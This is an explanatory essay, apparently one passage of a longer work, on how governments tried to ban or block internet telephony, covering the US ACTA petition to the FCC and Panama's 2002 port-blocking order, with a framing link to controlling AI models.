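# National bans on internet telephony and what they show about controlling AI models

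## How internet calls work and where a state can stop them

Internet telephony, or VoIP (voice over Internet Protocol), sends voice calls as packets of data over the internet or another network that uses the same protocol. From the 1990s on, dozens of governments banned it, restricted it or reserved it for the national telephone company, usually because it took income from that company. Callers often needed only a computer, a connection and a program that anyone could copy. The bans therefore provide evidence on whether a state can stop people from using software that they can copy.

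The same question now arises for AI models. An AI model consists of files that hold its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the code that runs them. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests from customers, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. An export control requires a licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons, and the list can include model weights as well as chips.

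### From microphone to loudspeaker

The public telephone network, which licensed operators run and which serves ordinary fixed and mobile numbers, was built around circuits. Its exchanges set up a path between two telephones and hold it open until someone hangs up. An internet call travels as separate pieces of data, with no path held open for it. The caller's program turns the signal from the microphone into numbers, compresses them and splits the result into short pieces. Each piece gets a header with an address, and machines called routers pass it along, possibly by a different route from the piece before it. The receiving program puts the pieces in order, fills the gaps left by late or missing ones, and plays the sound.

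The packets that carry an internet call are small. Baset and Schulzrinne (2004), in *An Analysis of the Skype Peer-to-Peer Internet Telephony Protocol*, recorded calls on Skype, a calling program launched the year before. They counted roughly 140 packets a second in the two directions together, each with 67 bytes of content, about as much data as a short sentence of text. The packets do need to arrive on time, because gaps of four seconds make a conversation very difficult, while the same delay hardly matters for an email.

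There are three kinds of internet call, and the kind determines which rules can apply. A computer-to-computer call stays on the internet from end to end. Smartphones count as computers here, so a call between two WhatsApp users is of this kind. A computer-to-phone call starts in a program and ends at an ordinary phone number, so it has to pass through a gateway, which is equipment that connects the internet to the public telephone network. In a phone-to-phone call, both people use ordinary telephones, and gateways near each of them convert the call to packets and back. Someone using a prepaid calling card may make such a call without knowing that it goes over the internet.

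At the start of the century, gateways were the greatest threat to telephone companies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, expected most computer-to-computer traffic to be conversations that nobody would have paid for by telephone. Phone-to-phone calls, which passed through gateways, mostly replaced calls on the ordinary network, according to the ITU's *Report of the Secretary-General on IP Telephony* (2001). Calls of every kind over IP networks made up just over 3 per cent of international traffic in 2000. Paul Brodsky of the research firm TeleGeography calculated that cross-border calls inside apps overtook the carriers' international traffic in 2016. Brodsky's *A Bit Over-The-Top* (2025) projected more than 1.3 trillion minutes of these calls for 2024, against 305 billion for the carriers.

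### Why a foreign call was worth so much

Delivering a call to the number dialled is called termination, and the operator that does it charges for it. For most of the twentieth century, the operators at either end of an international call were national monopolies. They negotiated a price per minute, called the accounting rate, and almost always split it in half. The half that the sending operator owed was called the settlement rate. The operators offset their traffic against each other, and whichever had sent more minutes paid the settlement rate on the excess.

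A country whose emigrants often phoned home could earn a lot from this. The United States sent far more calls than it received, and its net payments rose from about $40 million in 1970 to $2 billion in 1988, according to *Regulation of International Accounting Rates* (1990) by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator. By 1996 the deficit had reached $5.4 billion. The FCC's *International Settlement Rates* (1997) estimated that at least 70 per cent of that sum was above the cost of delivering the calls. The estimate comes from the paying side, but foreign monopolies did have a bargaining advantage. They could play competing American carriers off against one another, since a carrier that refused a monopoly's price lost the route to a rival. A US appeals court described the practice in *Cable & Wireless PLC v. FCC* (1999) and concluded that American callers were in effect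 subsidising government-owned telephone services abroad.

An example with invented figures shows what happens when a call bypasses the payment. A woman in country A talks for ten minutes to a landline in country B. The operators have agreed an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute, so the settlement rate is half that, $0.50. She pays her operator $9.00. The operator owes $5.00 of that to the incumbent in B (the established telephone company, often a monopoly and often state-owned), which spends $0.50 delivering the call and keeps $4.50.

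The next week she buys the same ten minutes from a VoIP company for $2.50. The company sends her voice over the internet to a gateway in B, and the gateway dials the landline as a local call at $0.08 a minute. The incumbent now collects $0.80 and keeps $0.30. She saves $6.50, of which $4.20 is the difference between the settlement payment and the price of a local call. If her mother installs a calling program on a computer, the incumbent gets nothing for the call beyond whatever it earns from the internet connection.

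The damage is worse because carriers pay only for the difference between the traffic in each direction. Suppose A sends B 100 million minutes a year and B sends back 40 million. B's incumbent receives $0.50 a minute on the difference of 60 million, or $30 million. If 20 million of the incoming minutes move to the internet, the payment drops to $20 million. Losing a fifth of the incoming minutes cuts this income by a third, though the incumbent recovers $1.6 million in local charges. People in B can also make their outgoing calls over the internet, in which case the incumbent loses the retail price of those calls but no longer owes a settlement on them.

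Some of the price difference came from engineering. *Voice over Internet Protocol* (Biggs 2009), a discussion paper for the ITU, put the cost of transmission over internet-type networks at as little as a quarter of the conventional cost. Maintenance could be 50 to 60 per cent cheaper, because a call may need only a tenth of the bandwidth. A quarter is probably the favourable end of the range. The ITU's 2001 report gives the same fraction as one company's forecast for its own network.

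Incumbents wanted these savings too. Biggs noted that by 2009 those in Bangladesh, Fiji, Ghana, Sudan and Tunisia were all carrying international traffic by VoIP, though they did not necessarily pass the savings on to customers. So a "ban on VoIP" usually determined who could sell calls and at what price, and seldom banned the technology itself.

Governments also had a stake, as owners of the incumbents and as tax collectors. Between about 2009 and 2014, fifteen African states fixed the price of delivering a call from abroad above the market rate and took a set part of it. The price rose by 97 per cent on average, according to *Surtaxes on International Incoming Traffic in Africa* (2014), a study by the consultancy Deloitte for the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body. In Burundi it rose from about 131 francs a minute to 455, of which the government kept 162. In Ghana incoming traffic fell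 by 27 per cent in five months, and one operator reported that calls through illegal SIM boxes had risen by 279 per cent between 2010 and 2013. SIM boxes are gateways filled with mobile SIM cards that make foreign calls look like cheap local ones.

The operators wanted the surtaxes removed, and Deloitte did not check the data they supplied. But *International Traffic Termination*, a paper from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, found much the same pattern. It concluded that mandated higher charges cut traffic, possibly by enough to cancel the expected gain in revenue. A high termination price is thus partly self-defeating, because it funds the network but also gives people a financial reason to avoid the charge.

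Incumbents had a serious argument for protecting the money. Profits on foreign calls had long paid for cheap local service and new lines, and some developing countries feared that they could not extend their networks without settlements. The ITU reported this fear in 2001 but noted that net settlements had been falling since the mid-1990s, arguably for reasons that had little to do with the internet, such as competition and pressure from the countries that paid. Brodsky's *How Do Wholesale Carriers Fit In the Global Traffic Picture?* shows that wholesale revenue from calls to fixed lines has collapsed, but calls to mobiles still bring in around $11.5 billion, almost the same as ten years ago.

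### Six places to enforce a rule

Calling software has six control points, which are the people or things a state can act on to stop internet calls.

| Control point | What a rule there can reach | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who writes the program | New versions and their features | Copies already in circulation; developers abroad |
| Distributor, such as a shop, download site or app store | Most people's first installation, and their updates | Programs already on a device; copies from friends or foreign sites |
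| Network, meaning the companies that carry internet traffic | Traffic to and from every service, foreign ones included | Traffic that their equipment cannot recognise |
| Gateway between the internet and the telephone network | Calls to and from ordinary numbers | Calls between two computers or two apps |
| Provider, which runs the accounts and servers and sells the minutes | Companies with a licence, staff or income in the country | Companies with none of these |
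| User | Anyone in the country | Use that nobody notices |

The provider would be the obvious target for a state that wanted to stop calls, and with the old telephone service it was the only target needed. Internet calls made that control weaker. When a call starts on a computer, the user's own machine converts the speech, so no company has to be present in the caller's country, and regulators in many countries can act only against companies that are. The US National Academies noted that voice can cross a network without the knowledge of the company that runs it, and that the servers that set up the call may be in another country. After the set-up, packets may flow directly between the two callers. The National Academies' *Collisions Between Existing Industries and Emerging Internet Industries* explained that a provider with that design could not carry out an order to tap the conversation.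 This gave police and security services a reason to dislike the technology that had nothing to do with revenue.

Governments can enforce a ban through network operators instead. There are few of them, they need licences, they cannot leave, and in many countries the largest is the incumbent whose income is at stake. Some governments also put their own equipment on the operators' lines. The GSMA's *Traffic Monitoring* (2022) describes systems that record telephone traffic in real time for the regulator, to catch SIM boxes and to check how much money the state is due. In some countries these systems have spread from foreign calls to text messages, data use and mobile payments. Operators complain about this partly because they bear the burden, but the expansion also matters because equipment bought to enforce one rule makes the next one cheaper to enforce.

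Distributors mattered little when people downloaded programs from thousands of websites. They matter more now because two companies supply most of the world's smartphones with software through their app stores.

Some forbidden use gets through at every one of these points. Leakage is the share of forbidden use that continues despite a rule, and how much of it a state can tolerate depends on the rule's purpose. A telephone company that wants to protect its income can tolerate a few thousand students who know how to get around a block, as long as the general public keeps paying for calls. A police force that wants to listen to particular suspects cannot tolerate that leakage, because suspects have the most reason to get around the block.

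### Blocking on the network, and the answers to it

The technical contest over internet calls has mostly taken place on the network. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, written for the IRTF, a research body of internet engineers, sorts the entries on censors' blocklists into keywords, domain names, protocols and addresses (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023). Keywords are of little use against spoken conversation, so censors block calls by port, by address or by recognising the protocol. A milder option is throttling, which slows the traffic instead of blocking it.

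Skype is the best-documented example of a program that could get past all of these. It launched in 2003, had more than 100 million users by 2007, and closed in 2025. Its makers had previously built the file-sharing program KaZaA, and they reused its peer-to-peer design, in which users' computers do work that a company's servers would otherwise do.

**Ports.** Each packet carries a port number, which tells the receiving machine which program the packet is for. Many applications have a customary port, and a state can block one by having all packets that use its port discarded. This method costs little, and Panama relied on it in 2002 when it ordered the blocking of 24 ports. A program can evade the block by using another port. Skype picked one at random when a user installed it. Baset and Schulzrinne found that if that port failed, Skype used ports 80 and 443, which a state cannot block without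 blocking the web because they carry ordinary and secure web pages.

They also timed how long it took to sign in to Skype. It took three to seven seconds on an open connection and about 34 seconds behind a firewall that dropped all traffic of the type Skype preferred for speech. Calls still went through once the user had signed in.

**Addresses.** Network equipment can instead discard packets to or from listed machines, or refuse to look up a service's domain name. This works well against a company that runs its calls through a few servers, but badly when the addresses keep changing. Skype fell between the two. Its only central component was a login server, which kept the same address throughout the experiments, so blocking that address would have stopped people from signing in until the company moved the server. The rest of the network had no fixed address to block. Any user with a good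 connection could become a "super node", a contact point for others, and each copy of the program kept a list of up to 200 of them. When a firewall stood between two callers, the program relayed their speech through a third user's computer, without asking that user's permission for the call or providing a way to turn relaying off.

**Deep packet inspection** equipment examines the contents or pattern of packets, not just their headers, to work out which application sent them. A state can then block one program without blocking others, whatever ports and addresses that program uses. Calls can be encrypted to counter this, as Skype's were, but encryption hides the content of a call better than it hides that a call is taking place.

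Bonfiglio, Mellia and colleagues (2007), in *Revealing Skype Traffic*, built two tests on that weakness. The first measured randomness. Well-encrypted data looks random, but when Skype used the faster of the internet's two main delivery methods, it had to leave a few bytes at the start of each message in a regular form, and that combination made its traffic recognizable. The second test checked for the small packets that speech produces at short, steady intervals. The researchers tried both on 95 hours of traffic from their campus in Turin. Of some 76,000 streams long enough to judge, the combined tests wrongly flagged six as Skype. They identified 147 of the 163 Skype calls to ordinary telephones. They did not flag 304 of 1,014 streams between Skype users, but many of those were video, files or chat, which a test for voice should reject.

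Six errors in 76,000 is a very good laboratory result, but at that rate a national network with 100 million such streams would wrongly cut off about 8,000. Each test was also much weaker on its own. On the network of an Italian internet company, Bonfiglio and colleagues found that the rhythm test flagged 27,437 streams as calls between Skype users, but only 50 were. Most of the others came from the company's own internet telephone service, so an incumbent that blocked by rhythm alone could have cut off its own customers' calls.

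Calls to ordinary phone numbers, the ones that threatened termination income, were easier to find. Skype sent them to its gateways on one fixed port, 12340, so even simple port blocking would have stopped them until the company changed the port.

Throttling slows a service down while leaving it nominally available. Calls suffer first because speech has to arrive in real time. In the 2004 experiments, a Skype call needed about 2 kilobytes a second in each direction for reasonable quality, and at 1.5 kilobytes the voice was almost unintelligible. A text message would get through at either speed without noticeable delay. Users also have trouble telling a throttled call from a bad connection, so a state can easily deny throttling. Better compression helps callers a little, but a state can always reduce the speed further. To throttle calls, a state must distinguish them from other traffic by deep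 packet inspection or a list of addresses, so throttling has the same weaknesses as those methods.

The most general way around all four methods is a VPN, a service that sends a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Anyone monitoring the local network sees one stream to that server, but not the ports, addresses or contents of the call. The call enters the open internet at the server, in a country that permits it. A state can respond by blocking known VPN servers or by using deep packet inspection to detect VPN protocols. But banks and foreign companies use the same protocols to connect their offices, so a government that blocks them all cuts off businesses it wants to keep, and one that makes exceptions has to decide who gets them. Ordinary callers have to find, install and often pay for a VPN. The longer route also delays every packet, and speech tolerates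 delay less well than their other traffic does.

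## United States: the 1996 petition to ban telephone software

In March 1996 America's Carriers Telecommunication Association (ACTA), a trade body of small and medium-sized long-distance carriers, asked the FCC to make software companies stop selling programs for internet calls. The FCC invited comments but never granted the request. Over the next nine years it left the programs unregulated and imposed duties on the companies that connected internet calls to the telephone network.

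*Cacophony Over Telephony* (Powell, 1996) named two of the programs, VocalTec's Internet Phone and Quarterdeck's WebTalk. The caller and the recipient each needed a computer with a sound card, a microphone and a modem, and both had to be online with the software running when the call began. The programs attracted users because calls were cheaper. ACTA itself estimated that internet access cost about 3.3 cents a minute, compared with about 22 cents for an average residential long-distance call.

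Few people used the programs yet. The consultant Jeff Pulver estimated 55,000 to 60,000 weekly users, according to a 1997 FCC staff paper on the ITU's website. But by then Netscape and Microsoft had built internet calling into versions of their web browsers, so a ban on calling software would soon have affected the browsers most people used.

### ACTA's argument and the replies

In American law a common carrier is a company that carries messages for the public for a fee. Long-distance carriers needed a certificate from the FCC and had to publish their prices. ACTA argued that companies selling programs that turned a computer into a long-distance telephone were providing long-distance service, and so were common carriers without certificates. It asked the FCC to order these companies to stop at once, confirm its authority over telephone service on the internet, and write rules for that service.

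No statute gave the FCC explicit power over internet calls, so ACTA relied on *United States v. Southwestern Cable*, a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court had let the FCC regulate cable television because the agency could not otherwise carry out its existing duties. ACTA also argued that it was unfair for its members to pay charges that supported public goals, such as affordable telephone service throughout the country, when the software companies did not. Freiden's *Dialing for dollars* describes this argument as a demand for regulatory parity.

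ACTA filed nearly the same petition in Florida two weeks later. The Florida Public Service Commission's *Order Denying Petition for Declaratory Ruling, Institution of Rulemaking and Injunctive Relief* (1996) quotes it at length. ACTA asked for a temporary injunction against sales of the software in the state. It argued that a Florida law forbidding telephone companies to give free service also made it illegal to sell a program that let people talk for free. It also warned that people would use the technology for gambling, prostitution and drug dealing.

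ACTA's most concrete evidence was a study of congestion in telephone exchanges. Lines that served internet providers were busy for 43 to 47 minutes of their peak hour, while the average for the whole exchange was 5 minutes. Relieving one exchange had cost a reported $2 million, and the internet provider there brought in about $20,000 a month. These were real costs, but someone reading web pages tied up a line just as much as someone talking. The study therefore supported charging internet providers more, but not singling out calling software.

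The Clinton administration opposed the petition. The NTIA (1996), the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, replied in a letter of 8 May 1996 that the software companies sold goods and provided no service. The customer started the call, and the seller transmitted nothing. This mattered because the Telecommunications Act, which Congress had passed that February, defined both telecommunications services and carriers in terms of transmission. If selling a calling program made a company a carrier, the makers of telephones and fax machines would be carriers too.

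The NTIA also described internet calling as "limited and cumbersome" and saw no credible evidence that it harmed long-distance companies. It said the FCC would have time to act if harm appeared later. Internet users had begun to object even earlier. McCullagh (1996), in *More on ACTA petition to FCC urging regulation of the Internet*, called the petition another threat to the internet, coming straight after the Communications Decency Act, a law against indecent material online.

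Florida's commissioners rejected ACTA's petition in December 1996 for much the same reason as the NTIA. They compared the software to equipment on the customer's premises, which neither they nor the FCC regulated. They added that gateways, which companies were then testing, might deserve different treatment. A gateway company, unlike a software seller, helps carry the call.

### What the FCC decided, and when

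The FCC seems to have let the ACTA petition lapse without a ruling, though its later decisions reject the petition's legal theory. Some accounts say the agency settled the petition in 2004, when it ruled on a service run by Pulver's company, but the FCC's own documents contradict this. The FCC's *Report to Congress* (1998) states that the agency had not yet "formally considered the legal status of IP telephony", which rules out any decision in the first two years. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2004), usually called the Pulver order, never mentions ACTA and grants only a petition that Pulver's company had filed in February 2003. The FCC's *IP-Enabled Services* (2004), a notice adopted the same day, describes the VoIP petitions then awaiting a decision, and ACTA's is not among them.

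The 1998 report came out of a dispute over the universal service fund, which subsidises telephone service for people on low incomes and in places where it is expensive to provide. Several senators wanted companies that sold internet calls to pay into the fund. The FCC responded by distinguishing between types of internet call. A company that only sold software or equipment was not providing telecommunications, because it transmitted nothing. In a computer-to-computer call, the internet provider did not seem to be providing telecommunications either, and might not know that its customers were making calls.

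The FCC treated phone-to-phone calls differently, and proposed four tests for them: the company advertised a voice or fax service, customers used ordinary telephones, they could dial ordinary numbers, and the content arrived unchanged. A service that met all four had the characteristics of a telephone service, even if its calls crossed the internet. The agency declined to make this a binding ruling. It had little need to hurry, since it found no immediate threat to the universal service fund, and internet providers took in only about $5 billion in 1997, compared with about $100 billion for long-distance companies.

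In the Pulver order, the FCC gave the first firm answer about calls that stay on the internet. Pulver's service, Free World Dialup, gave each member a five- or six-digit number and told members who else was online and at what internet address. Members' own devices then connected the calls over broadband they bought elsewhere. Because the service transmitted nothing and charged nothing, the FCC classed it as an "information service", exempt from the rules for carriers. Verizon, Qwest and AT&T agreed that it was not a telecommunications service, so by then some of the country's largest telephone companies were unwilling to repeat ACTA's 1996 argument.

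The ruling covered only free calls between members with broadband, and the FCC expressly excluded any call that began or ended on the public telephone network. Commissioner Michael Copps still dissented. The wiretap law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), requires carriers to make their systems capable of interception but exempts information services. The FBI had asked the FCC to decide whether CALEA applied before classifying the service, and Copps thought it reckless not to wait.

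### Duties for companies connected to the telephone network

Vonage sold a service much closer to an ordinary telephone line. Its customers plugged a telephone into an adapter, received an ordinary number and could call ordinary telephones through gateways. In September 2003 Minnesota's regulator ordered Vonage to follow the state's telephone rules. A federal court blocked the order a month later. The court held that Vonage used telecommunications services but did not provide them, according to the FCC's 2004 notice.

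The FCC sided with Vonage against the state in November 2004, ruling that the service was interstate and therefore under FCC authority (RCR Wireless News, *FCC VoIP ruling could impact USF bill*). Vonage no longer risked having to follow fifty different sets of state telephone rules. But the FCC kept putting off deciding whether Vonage was a telecommunications service or an information service. Public Knowledge was still asking for an answer in 2022 (*Petition for Declaratory Ruling*).

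In the meantime the FCC imposed telephone duties one at a time. In 2005 it required "interconnected" VoIP providers to connect emergency calls. The FCC's *E911 Requirements for IP-Enabled Service Providers* (2005) defines these as services that generally let users both receive calls from the public telephone network and make calls to it. This definition excludes programs that only link computers. As worded, it also excludes services that allow calls in only one direction, so companies could sell one-way calls to ordinary numbers without taking on the duty.

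Wiretap access took a similar course. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned for it, and the FCC published a proposal in August 2004. Channel Futures' *Linking to the Law* expected the proposal to affect a range of VoIP companies that CALEA had not covered. The FCC applied the law to interconnected providers in 2005, then asked in *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005) whether it should cover more VoIP providers. Copps's worry about wiretaps had therefore led to new duties for interconnected providers, while people could still use unconnected software freely.

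The technology spread despite these duties. By June 2024, 74.5 per cent of residential and 80.2 per cent of business landline service ran over IP, according to the FCC.

### A telephone company that blocked VoIP

The FCC did act against one company in these years, Madison River, but for blocking internet calls. Madison River was a rural telephone company based in North Carolina that also sold internet access. When Vonage customers complained that they could no longer make calls, Vonage found that the ports its service used were blocked. It rerouted the calls for a time, according to Out-Law, and took the matter to the FCC.

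The FCC opened an inquiry on 11 February 2005 and settled it about three weeks later. In the FCC's *Consent Decree* (2005), Madison River agreed to pay $15,000 and to stop blocking ports used for VoIP or otherwise preventing its customers from using it. The promise lasted at most 30 months. *FCC Slaps Fine on VoIP-blocking Telecom* (Mark, 2005) called the payment a fine, but the decree describes it as voluntary and contains no finding that the company broke the law.

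The inquiry rested on a section of the Communications Act that requires common carriers to act justly and reasonably. The FCC used the law on carriers against a carrier that interfered with software companies' customers, whereas ACTA had wanted it used against the software companies themselves. The FCC did not turn the settlement into a general rule. Hachman (2005), in *FCC*, reported that a few days later two FCC officials told an industry meeting that market forces, not regulation, would probably prevent a repeat. That was optimistic for rural areas, where customers might have no other broadband company to choose.

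### Why the FCC did not ban the software

The FCC may have held back because it favoured competition, or because it doubted that anyone could police software. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In 1998 the FCC wrote that packets carrying voice were "indistinguishable from other types of packets". In the Pulver order it accepted that Pulver could not tell where its members were. The service had about 141,000 members in more than 170 countries, did not check the names and addresses they gave, and handled only the signals that set up a call.

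The FCC, however, made the remark about packets to explain why internet providers were not telephone companies, and it discussed the members' locations to show that a state could not separate calls within its borders from all the others. Neither passage was about a ban, and neither the NTIA nor the Florida commissioners argued that a ban would fail. ACTA's targets were companies that sold products openly under their own names, so an order against them would have had some effect even though copies remained in circulation.

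The government's other actions also suggest that feasibility was not the main obstacle. In the same years, it was using export licences to control encryption software. In 2004 the FCC refused to make Pulver locate its members, partly because it saw no purpose in doing so just to fit an internet service into old legal categories. In 2005 it avoided the difficulty of tracing callers by requiring connected providers to ask each customer where they would use the service and to pass that location on with emergency calls.

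The evidence for competition policy is more direct. In 1980 the FCC decided not to regulate services that added computer processing to telephone lines, because the market was competitive and easy to enter. In 1998 it credited that decision with part of the internet's rapid growth. In its 2004 notice, the FCC explained that much of telephone regulation had begun as a way to control a monopoly, and asked whether there was any compelling reason to extend it to a market without a monopoly. In the Pulver order, the FCC asserted jurisdiction over Free World Dialup but expressly declined to use it to impose economic regulation.

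The United States also had a national interest in cheap calls, since American carriers paid more in settlements than they received, and the FCC noted in 1998 that internet calls were pushing settlement rates down. A government that owned the national telephone company and relied partly on those payments would have seen lower rates as a loss. The US government had no such stake in ACTA's members, which were private companies in a competitive market asking for protection from another competitor.

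Agencies seldom admit in writing that they could not enforce a rule, so the FCC's papers may understate its doubts about policing software. Even so, the papers suggest that competition policy was the main reason the FCC did not ban the programs. Because the FCC never ordered anyone to stop selling them, the American case does not show how much leakage a ban would have had, meaning how many people would have kept calling with copies they already had or with programs from abroad.

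## Panama: blocking 24 ports in 2002

On 25 October 2002, Panama's regulator banned internet calls by ordering every internet provider in the country to block 24 ports that carried them. This applied the ban to the network rather than to the companies that sold calling software. The Supreme Court suspended the order 31 days later.

In December 2006 the VON Coalition (2006), a lobby group of VoIP companies, complained about Panama to the US Trade Representative, which negotiates American trade agreements. The regulator, by then renamed the Autoridad Nacional de los Servicios Publicos, replied in January 2007 in its *USTR 1377 Report*. It identified the order as Resolution JD-3576 and justified it by citing the exclusive rights of Cable & Wireless Panama, the incumbent. The trade ministry, MICI (2007), quoted this reply in a letter to Washington on 16 January.

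### A monopoly with ten weeks left

In May 1997 Panama sold 49 per cent of its national telephone company to Cable & Wireless of Britain for $651 million. The state kept another 49 per cent and the workers held the rest, according to the US embassy's *Panama's Telecom/Tech Sector* (2004), a cable to Washington. The shares came with the sole right to provide local, national and international calls, payphones and leased voice lines until 31 December 2002.

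The industry must have known that date well in advance. A consultant's legal analysis for the equipment maker Cisco, which McCullagh (2002) published in *Cisco analysis of Panama's Internet telephony regulations*, gave it in 1998. In October 2000 the regulator began consulting the public on rules for basic telephone services, according to the official gazette (Gaceta Oficial, 2001). The right that Resolution JD-3576 protected had 67 days left.

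Selling internet calls was illegal in Panama long before the regulator blocked any ports. Panama licensed services regardless of the technology used, so the incumbent's exclusive right to carry voice calls covered the internet as well as satellite links and leased lines. The Cisco analysis reports that the regulator and the incumbent both took this view, but that both knew violators were hard to track.

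The regulator had tried pursuing them one at a time. In February 1998 Cable & Wireless complained that the firm Cellphone Panamá was bringing in foreign calls over an international circuit and feeding them into the telephone network through 23 ordinary local lines. Inspectors found the lines and took away the equipment. The regulator ruled against the firm in December 2001, nearly four years after the complaint, and the government's lawyers were still defending that decision in February 2003 (Procuraduría de la Administración, *Vista N°091*, 2003). According to the VON Coalition, the government also fined internet cafes between $10,000 and $50,000 for letting customers make internet calls. But Panama had more than 250 internet cafes by mid-2003, and people with a computer at home could make internet calls without going to one.

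The state also had its own money at stake, because it charged a flat tax of $1 on every international call. The embassy named the unpaid tax as the basis for the order, while the regulator mentioned only the exclusive rights in its 2007 account. In *A Panamanian Platypus*, a column for the trade paper Network World, Bradner (2002) found both arguments in the order and wrote that Cable & Wireless had prodded the government into issuing it. According to *Panama bans voice over IP*, an article in The Register, the company told reporters that the regulator had made the decision. Both could be true, since the company could have asked for an order that only the regulator could issue. The embassy later described the state's 49 per cent stake as a conflict of interest.

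### What providers had to do

The regulator put the number of ports at 24, and the website Linux and Main published a list of 24 port numbers, from 1034 to 51201. McCullagh (2002) forwarded that list in *Panama requires ISPs to block Internet telephony*, along with parts of the order translated into English by a reporter in Panama. Some early reports, including *Panama begins blocking IP ports*, gave the number as 46.

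All 24 were ports for UDP (User Datagram Protocol), the faster of the internet's two main delivery methods and the one that suits live speech. Providers had five days from publication to carry out these steps:

1. Find every border router, meaning a router that connects the provider's network to another company's. The order also covered the provider's firewall or main router.
2. Load the 24 port numbers into each of these machines as a filter for UDP traffic.
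3. Set the machine to check packets in both directions. It reads the header to see whether a packet uses UDP. If so, it reads the two port numbers that follow, one for the sending program and one for the receiving program.
4. Discard the packet if either number is on the list, and pass on everything else.

A caller whose program used one of these ports would have heard nothing and received no explanation. The provider could block the call without knowing who was calling or what they were talking about. In cases that needed immediate action, telecommunications law allowed the regulator to fine a company up to 10,000 balboas (US$10,000) a day until it obeyed. The Registro Judicial (2002), a collection of court decisions, quotes the provision.

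The engineer David Reed objected, in a message that McCullagh forwarded with the port list, that a network that filters by port is no longer the internet, because internet standards expect a router to read only the address on a packet. Bradner agreed that such filters made it harder to invent new applications, but noted that company firewalls had already begun to have the same effect.

Besides the 24 ports, the order required providers to block "any other that could be used in the future", in the reporter's English wording. UDP has 65,536 port numbers, and a calling program can use almost any of them. If the regulator had applied the clause literally, providers would have had to find and block every port that a calling service moved to. The reporter remarked that this could end with all UDP ports being blocked.

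Blocking them all would have cut off clock synchronisation, much audio and video, and most lookups in the domain name system, which computers use to find websites by name. Calls could still have continued at lower quality, because a program can also send speech by TCP, the slower delivery method that web pages use. One commenter on Slashdot's *Panama Decrees Block To Kill VoIP Service* (2002) was already using a calling program that did this. Perhaps the regulator only wanted the power to add a few ports later without passing a new resolution. The court suspended the order before anyone had to settle what the clause required.

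### Too much and too little

The filter blocked all traffic on the 24 ports, including traffic that had nothing to do with calls. When a computer looks up a website's name, for example, it picks one of its own spare ports to receive the answer, usually one with a high number. If it picked one of the 24, the filter discarded the answer. The programmer Steve Langasek raised this problem in a letter that McCullagh published with the Cisco analysis. He feared that every computer exchanging traffic with Panama would need an update to avoid those ports.

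That was probably too pessimistic. A computer that chose at random from the 64,512 ports numbered 1024 and above would hit a blocked one about once in 2,700 tries, and a program that got no answer could usually ask again. Still, rare failures with no visible pattern are hard to diagnose. Langasek also corrected the first reports, which had listed telnet, an old remote-login service, among the services likely to be affected, even though it does not use UDP.

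Businesses that used internet calling lawfully stood to lose more. The Linux and Main report pointed out that the order blocked their calls too, because the filter identified traffic only by port number and could not check for a licence.

The block might also have affected foreigners, because a packet travelling between two other countries through a Panamanian provider would meet the same filter. The embassy wrote in 2004 that 80 per cent of voice and internet traffic between North and South America passed through Panama's fibre-optic hubs, which would make this a serious problem. A Slashdot commenter thought it unlikely, because most traffic in the hemisphere went through the United States and most packets that reached Panama were bound for someone there. The embassy's figure does not settle the question, because traffic can pass through a cable station without entering a local internet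 provider's border router, and the order applied only to the providers' machines.

The filter also missed some obvious targets. Lawrence (2002), an engineer at the British research company Roke Manor, noticed in *Panama blocks IP Telephony* that the list omitted port 5060, the customary port for SIP, a widely used standard for setting up internet calls. The list also omitted port 1719, which belongs to the rival standard H.323. Oman's telephone company covered both when it blocked calls a few years later. The choice of ports makes more sense if Panama's regulator had particular companies in mind. In 2007 the regulator described the 24 as ports that unlicensed operators were using, and Linux and Main expected the block to hurt commercial companies such as Net2Phone and Dialpad.

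Bradner pointed out that such a company could set its servers to use different ports. Most of the servers were abroad, where the Panamanian regulator could not forbid the change, and an updated program could handle it without customers having to understand it. Within days of the order, Linux and Main was asking readers for relay servers on ports that were harder to block.

### What happened in 31 days

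The Supreme Court suspended the resolution on 25 November 2002 by Order 2608-02. Schiefner's *Panama blocks IP Telephony* (2002) repeats a German news report that the court had abolished the resolution. But the regulator and the embassy both describe a suspension, which was still in force in April 2004. Neither gives the court's reasons.

Providers had five days to comply, so the order required them to block for at most about 26 of the 31 days. Some called the scheme unworkable and planned a protest. It is unclear how many had installed the filters, or how thoroughly.

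Nobody seems to have measured what happened to calls in those weeks. That would have required the incumbent's international minutes before, during and after the blocking, and some count of calls on other ports. The surviving evidence is a set of predictions from the first days of November. They are good predictions because they rest on how ports work, and they show that a calling service could easily evade the block, but not how many services did so or how many customers followed them. Even a sharp fall in internet calls would not have proved that the block could last, because a month may have been too short for companies to change their servers and send out new software.

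The block could still have worked for Cable & Wireless even if some callers evaded it. As another Slashdot commenter noted, the company only needed internet calls to become too awkward for most people. Panama is therefore weak evidence that port blocking fails, but better evidence that a quick order based on a list of ports will be poorly targeted.

### The incumbent tries again in 2006

On 20 May 2006, Cable & Wireless began blocking calling services on its own initiative, without notice or permission, according to the VON Coalition. This time it blocked particular internet addresses, so changing ports no longer helped. The block covered all of the company's high-speed customers, who made up the vast majority of high-speed customers in Panama.

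Cable & Wireless first denied the blocking and then defended it. The company argued that it owned the network and that its contracts forbade customers from sending voice over the internet. It had made a similar argument in February 2005, when it sued a VoIP company for selling calls to its broadband customers without its permission.

The regulator had supported the incumbent, Cable & Wireless, in 2002, but on 8 June 2006 it ordered the company to stop all blocking of internet addresses (Resolution AN-062-CS). The order came 19 days after the blocking began, about as long as the FCC had taken to settle with Madison River the year before. The VON Coalition's complaint of December 2006 does not mention the order. The regulator replied to the complaint that no addresses were still blocked.

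This was a fairly bold step for an agency whose independence was in doubt. In October 2005 its head had told American diplomats that regulation in Panama did not yet have the autonomy needed for fair competition, according to *No Evidence of "Whipsawing" by Panamanian Telcoms* (2005), another embassy cable. Cable & Wireless still dominated the market, but the agency had fined it more than $1 million between 2001 and early 2004, mostly for delays in connecting competitors to its network.

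### Why the port blocking ended for good

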